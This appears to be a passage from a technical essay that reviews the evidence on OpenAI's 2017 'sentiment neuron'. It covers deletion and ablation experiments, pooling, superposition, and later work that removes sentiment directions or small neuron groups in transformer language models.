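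Adding "Wonderful" to a mildly negative sentence may also change its overall meaning, so that "positive" is no longer clearly the wrong label. For this reason, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the change should not affect the label, as when one city's name replaces another's. In a directional test, the change should push the prediction a certain way, or at least not the opposite way, as when "You are lame." is added to tweets about airlines. By that standard, Donnelly and Roegiest made a directional change and scored it as if it should have had no effect.

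Some of the final-state classifier's "errors" may be reasonable labels for the altered texts, and some of the mean-pooled classifier's stability may come from missing real changes in sentiment. Asking people to relabel a sample of the altered texts would show how often this happens. Such changes seem unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, because nearly all the negative SST sentences changed label, presumably including harsh ones after which "Wonderful" would sound sarcastic.

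The test also had no neutral ending for comparison, so its results could reflect a reaction to late sentiment or to any extra text. *Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) tested neutral text by adding random Wikipedia sentences to reviews at test time. Unlike OpenAI's, its networks learned the classification task directly and read each text both forwards and backwards. Without pooling, they lost the most accuracy when the extra sentences were on both sides of the review. Networks with mean-pooling also lost a lot of accuracy, while those that took each unit's maximum lost less. An average gives every position equal weight, so if two-thirds of a text is irrelevant, the relevant third contributes only a third of the average. Mean-pooling's stability in the 2019 test is therefore good evidence only for short additions.

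### What OpenAI had already noticed

Radford and colleagues described the neuron in 2017 as "an online estimate of the local sentiment", meaning that its value follows the tone of the passage the model is currently processing rather than summarizing the whole document. They also thought that the model was probably focusing on "the last few sentences" of long documents, and gave this as one reason for its weaker results on Yelp reviews. It scored 95.22% there, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used common words and short phrases. They repeated both remarks in their ICLR 2018 submission. OpenAI had also suggested in its announcement that the model struggles to remember information over hundreds or thousands of bytes.

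The idea of a bias towards the end of a text predates 2019, but OpenAI had not tested it by changing the endings. Donnelly and Roegiest did, and showed that adding a single word could reverse most of the classifier's answers for one sentiment. OpenAI had worried about long documents, but the added word did little harm there. It did the most damage to single sentences, which are short enough that forgetting the beginning should hardly matter.

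## What changing the model itself can show

In all of these tests, Donnelly and Roegiest left the language model intact, so the neuron kept feeding into the other units while the model processed text. This limits what their results can show about the neuron's role in the model.

In a typical SST sentence, the other units had about 110 chances to pick up the neuron's signal. The remaining 4,095 units might therefore classify sentiment well because they compute it from the words themselves or because they hold copies of what the neuron computed, and the deletion test gives the same result either way. If they hold copies, the neuron supplied the information that made it seem unnecessary.

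The accuracy figures do point to a lot of overlap. Suppose the neuron and the other units gave independent, normally distributed evidence about each sentence. An accuracy of $\Phi(d)$ then corresponds to evidence of strength $d$, and the two strengths combine as

$$d_{\text{all}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{neuron}}^2 + d_{\text{others}}^2}$$

On SST, the neuron's accuracy of 88.52% corresponds to a strength of 1.20, and the other units' 91.87% to 1.40. If the two were independent, their combined strength would be 1.84, giving an accuracy of nearly 97%, but the classifier with all the units scored only 91.76%. The neuron seems to add nothing to the others. Copying would explain this, but so would sentences that are hard for every unit.

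### The missing experiment

One way to separate these explanations is to stop the neuron from responding to the text while the model reads. If the neuron is unit $k$ and its average output over many reviews is $\bar{h}_k$, the experimenter would set

$$h_{k,t} = \bar{h}_k$$

after every byte, before the model continues. The output $h$ is the neuron's only route to the other units and to the model's predictions, so they would no longer learn anything from it about the text. Fixing the neuron's memory $c$ would not be enough, because its output gate could still vary with the text.

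The experimenter would then train a new classifier on the other 4,095 units. If its accuracy on SST stayed near 91.87%, those units would not depend on the neuron. If its accuracy fell much further than when other single units were held fixed in the same way, many of the 4,095 units must have depended on the neuron's signal.

The same run should also measure how well the model predicts the next byte. Fixing the neuron's value might barely change the average of 1.12 bits per byte even if the neuron matters, because many bytes just complete a word that is already obvious. The effect would probably be clearest where a word of praise or complaint begins.

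The choice of fixed value could matter too. The neuron's final values on IMDB form two separate peaks, so its average may be a value it rarely has at the end of a review. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing units in image networks at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. A useful check would be to replace the neuron's values with those recorded from another, randomly chosen review. These would be realistic but carry no information about the current text.

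OpenAI released the model's weights, so this experiment would take fairly few resources. A search of arXiv found no paper that reports it, though someone may have published the result elsewhere or run the experiment without publishing it.

### Fixing the neuron while the model writes

OpenAI's generation test intervened in the model. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on a larger scale in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. They used a 4,096-unit mLSTM based on NVIDIA's code. They gave the model a real review and had it write a new one, either normally or with the sentiment neuron's output held at +1 or −1. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, then checked whether the new review had the same sentiment as the original.

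Donnelly and Roegiest used 1,000 original reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and generated 20 new reviews from each original. On Amazon, fixing the neuron raised the share with matching sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp, the share fell from 71.0% to 70.1%. The standard errors were between 0.7 and 1.3 points, so the gain on Amazon is probably real and the change on Yelp could easily be due to chance.

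This test includes the comparison with an unmodified model that OpenAI's ten samples lacked. It suggests that "direct dial" is too strong a description, because about three in ten reviews had the wrong sentiment even with the neuron held at an extreme value. But the test may understate the neuron's influence, since the unmodified model had also read the original review and already tended to match its sentiment. Setting the neuron to the opposite of the original review's sentiment would be more informative. The test also used a different copy of the model, and it doesn't show whether the other units depend on the neuron when the model reads.

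### How other researchers used the 2019 result

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos described the 2019 result as if the neuron had been removed from the network itself. They also raised a wider objection to experiments that remove single units, and it applies to some readings of the 2019 result.

A network learns its weights with every unit present, so disabling a unit after training shows how the finished network performs without it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad and colleagues in which removing units one at a time suggested that selective units (those that respond mainly to one class of input) were no more important than others, while removing many together suggested that they were mildly useful.

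Donnelly and Roegiest avoided part of this problem by training a new classifier after each deletion, so no classifier had been trained with the missing unit. Redundancy doesn't undermine their conclusion either, because they were trying to show that other units also carry information about sentiment. It is a problem only for readers who infer that the neuron is unimportant to the language model.

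In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective units by adding a term to the training objective that discouraged units from becoming selective. The networks performed about as well, and sometimes better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later reported that selectivity matters early in training, so a unit could help a network learn and be dispensable afterwards. The equivalent experiment for the sentiment neuron would be to train a new mLSTM with a penalty on any single unit that tracks sentiment, and see whether it predicts reviews as well as the original. This would test whether such a model needs a sentiment neuron, which fixing the neuron's value in the existing model cannot do.

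Donnelly and Roegiest, for their part, cited Morcos and colleagues in support of their own conclusions. That study did intervene in running networks. It set units in image classifiers to zero and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

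In a separate experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. They then removed units in random order, whether or not they were interpretable. These networks were more sensitive to losing units than networks trained on the true labels. Donnelly and Roegiest seem to have merged the findings of the two experiments when they wrote that relying on interpretable neurons "may be a sign of overfitting".

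The image results are a good reason not to assume that a striking unit is important. But they describe a tendency across many units, and one outlier could still be essential. They also concern selectivity for the classes the networks were trained to output, whereas nobody trained OpenAI's model to output sentiment. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not examined selectivity for other kinds of features.

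### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, listed the sentiment neuron among examples of interpretable neurons, and cited both the 2019 paper and Morcos and colleagues as scepticism about such work. They proposed thinking about features instead. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being positive, and the network represents it as a direction across its units. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the network's state is

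$$\text{state} = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

A feature with a neuron of its own is a special case, in which $W_i$ is zero for every other unit.

This suggests a simple way to reconcile OpenAI's result with the 2019 tests. The model's sentiment direction could have a large weight on the sentiment neuron and small weights on many other units. The neuron would then be very informative by itself, but deleting it would still leave much of the direction in place. The mLSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which gives the model what Elhage and colleagues call a "privileged basis". They stress that this encourages features to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it.

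Their paper also shows why removing a direction can have side effects. A network can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition. In one of their examples, a network with two units represents five features as the corners of a pentagon. Removing one feature's direction leaves only a line. The other four features then fall into two pairs, and the features in each pair differ only in how far along the line they lie. A drop in accuracy after removing a "sentiment" direction could therefore come partly from damage to other features.

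Leavitt and Morcos had already suggested a way to test whether networks rely on single units or on directions across many units. If directions matter more, setting a direction to zero should hurt performance more than disabling a single selective unit. Later researchers did half of this test by removing a direction, though not in OpenAI's model.

### Removing a sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used sentences of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" to find a sentiment direction. They trained the direction so that swapping its value between a positive and a negative sentence had the largest possible effect on the model's next word. They then replaced its value with an average at every token and layer while the model Pythia-2.8b classified reviews. Their 2024 version, *Language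 Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, added a test on full-length IMDB reviews.

In August 2026, Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a direction without sentiment labels. He collected about 50 short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the model's internal state over each group, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. He removed it from three models at every token and layer by replacing each state $h$ with

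$$h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (November 2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues removed directions for emotions such as joy and anger from one layer in each of two small Qwen2.5 models. Together, the directions span a seven-dimensional space.

| Study | Model | Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss with random directions |
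|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Selected SST | 100% | 62% | Under 1 point |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Selected IMDB | 100% | 57% | Not given |
| Radwan | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SST | 87.96% | 82.45% | 0.15 points |
| Radwan | Qwen3-1.7B | SST | 84.40% | 68.58% | 0.88 points |
| Radwan | Qwen3-8B | SST | 87.61% | 50.46% | 0.08 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tweets | 87.17% | 77.83% | 0.78 points |
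| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Tweets | 87.50% | 77.83% | 0.46 points |

The intact model scored 100% because Tigges and colleagues kept only texts it had classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall. For SST, they also kept only texts with at least one comma. The results for random directions show that this selection doesn't explain the drop on SST. Chance accuracy was 50%, so removing the direction eliminated 38 of the model's 50 points above chance.

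They also removed the direction only at the commas, and accuracy fell to 82%. The model had apparently gathered sentiment from nearby words and stored it at the punctuation. OpenAI's neuron also tends to shift at the ends of phrases, but this similarity isn't evidence that the two models work alike.

Radwan's figures have to be interpreted differently because they come from a separate classifier, not from the models' own answers. He trained a logistic regression on each intact model's internal states and kept it fixed after removing the direction, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest retrained theirs. Removing a direction also removes its average value, which can shift every text's score the same way. Qwen3-8B's fall to 50.46% could therefore mean that the sentiment information was gone, or that the old classifier was giving almost every text the same label. Retraining the classifier would show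 which explanation is correct.

The random directions are also a weaker control than they seem. A direction taken from real data usually accounts for much more of a model's activity than a random one, so removing it disturbs the model more. Khan and colleagues found that removing the emotion directions changed 4.66% of the smaller model's activity and 8.10% of the larger one's, measured by squared size, while removing random directions changed only 0.77% and 0.35%.

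They therefore repeated the test, removing the emotion directions only partially so that the amount of change matched that of each of 50 random removals. On tweets, removing the emotion directions still lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than removing random ones in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger. On SST, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because this removal was only partial, the larger disturbance does not necessarily explain the rest of the nine-point losses on tweets. But none of the other studies in the table matched their controls in this way, so their large gaps between sentiment and random directions may overstate how special the sentiment direction is.

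Khan and colleagues also compared the emotion directions with a direction computed from sentiment labels. The emotion space contained 41% to 67% of the sentiment direction's squared length, so the two overlap heavily. Adding the sentiment direction to the models' states shifted their answers more than adding an overall positive-minus-negative emotion direction or any of 50 random directions. But they never removed the sentiment direction, so the study has no matched removal test for sentiment.

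A large loss of accuracy also doesn't mean that a direction controls what a model writes. When Radwan added his direction during text generation, it influenced the sentiment of text from Llama and Mistral models but had no significant effect on Qwen models, even though Qwen3-8B had lost by far the most accuracy in the removal test. Effects on classification and generation therefore need to be tested separately.

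### Small groups of neurons

Single neurons remain relevant despite the interest in directions. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked the neurons in each layer of a language model by their role in expressing an emotion and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Zeroing two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the strength of the emotion in the model's internal state, and zeroing up to 128 per layer had little further effect. This suggests that a few neurons can contribute far more than the rest, although the experiment measured an internal signal rather than the model's answers.

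The clearest recent evidence about behaviour comes from grammar. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parent is" and "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice and tested groups of different sizes. In one test, they kept a group active and held all other neurons at their averages, which should preserve the model's preference for the right verb if the group controls it. In the other, they held the group at its averages and left the other neurons active, which should destroy that preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

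These two tests correspond to "neuron only" and "neuron deleted" in the 2019 paper, but they take place inside a running model. The figure of about 100 units appears in both papers by coincidence. Donnelly and Roegiest chose their units at random and trained a classifier to read them, whereas Arora and colleagues picked the most influential ones and let the model produce its own answer.

None of these later results settles what the 2017 unit did, because they come from transformers. A transformer's layers pass along a shared state that has no privileged basis. Tigges and colleagues found, as they expected, that their sentiment directions were spread over many of its dimensions, so they had no obvious equivalent of OpenAI's neuron to remove. A transformer can also access earlier words directly, while the mLSTM has to store everything it retains in its units. This difference might make the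 neuron more important, or it might make the mLSTM more likely to store copies of the sentiment information in other units.

Even the missing experiment could leave some doubt. Tigges and colleagues mention "self-repair", in which other parts of a model compensate when one part stops working. If accuracy stayed about the same with the neuron fixed, that would show the model can work without it, but not that it normally does. Measuring how the other units change when the neuron is fixed would help. So would running Leavitt and Morcos's proposed comparison on OpenAI's own weights, which means fixing the neuron in one run, removing a whole sentiment direction in another, and comparing both with random changes of the same size.
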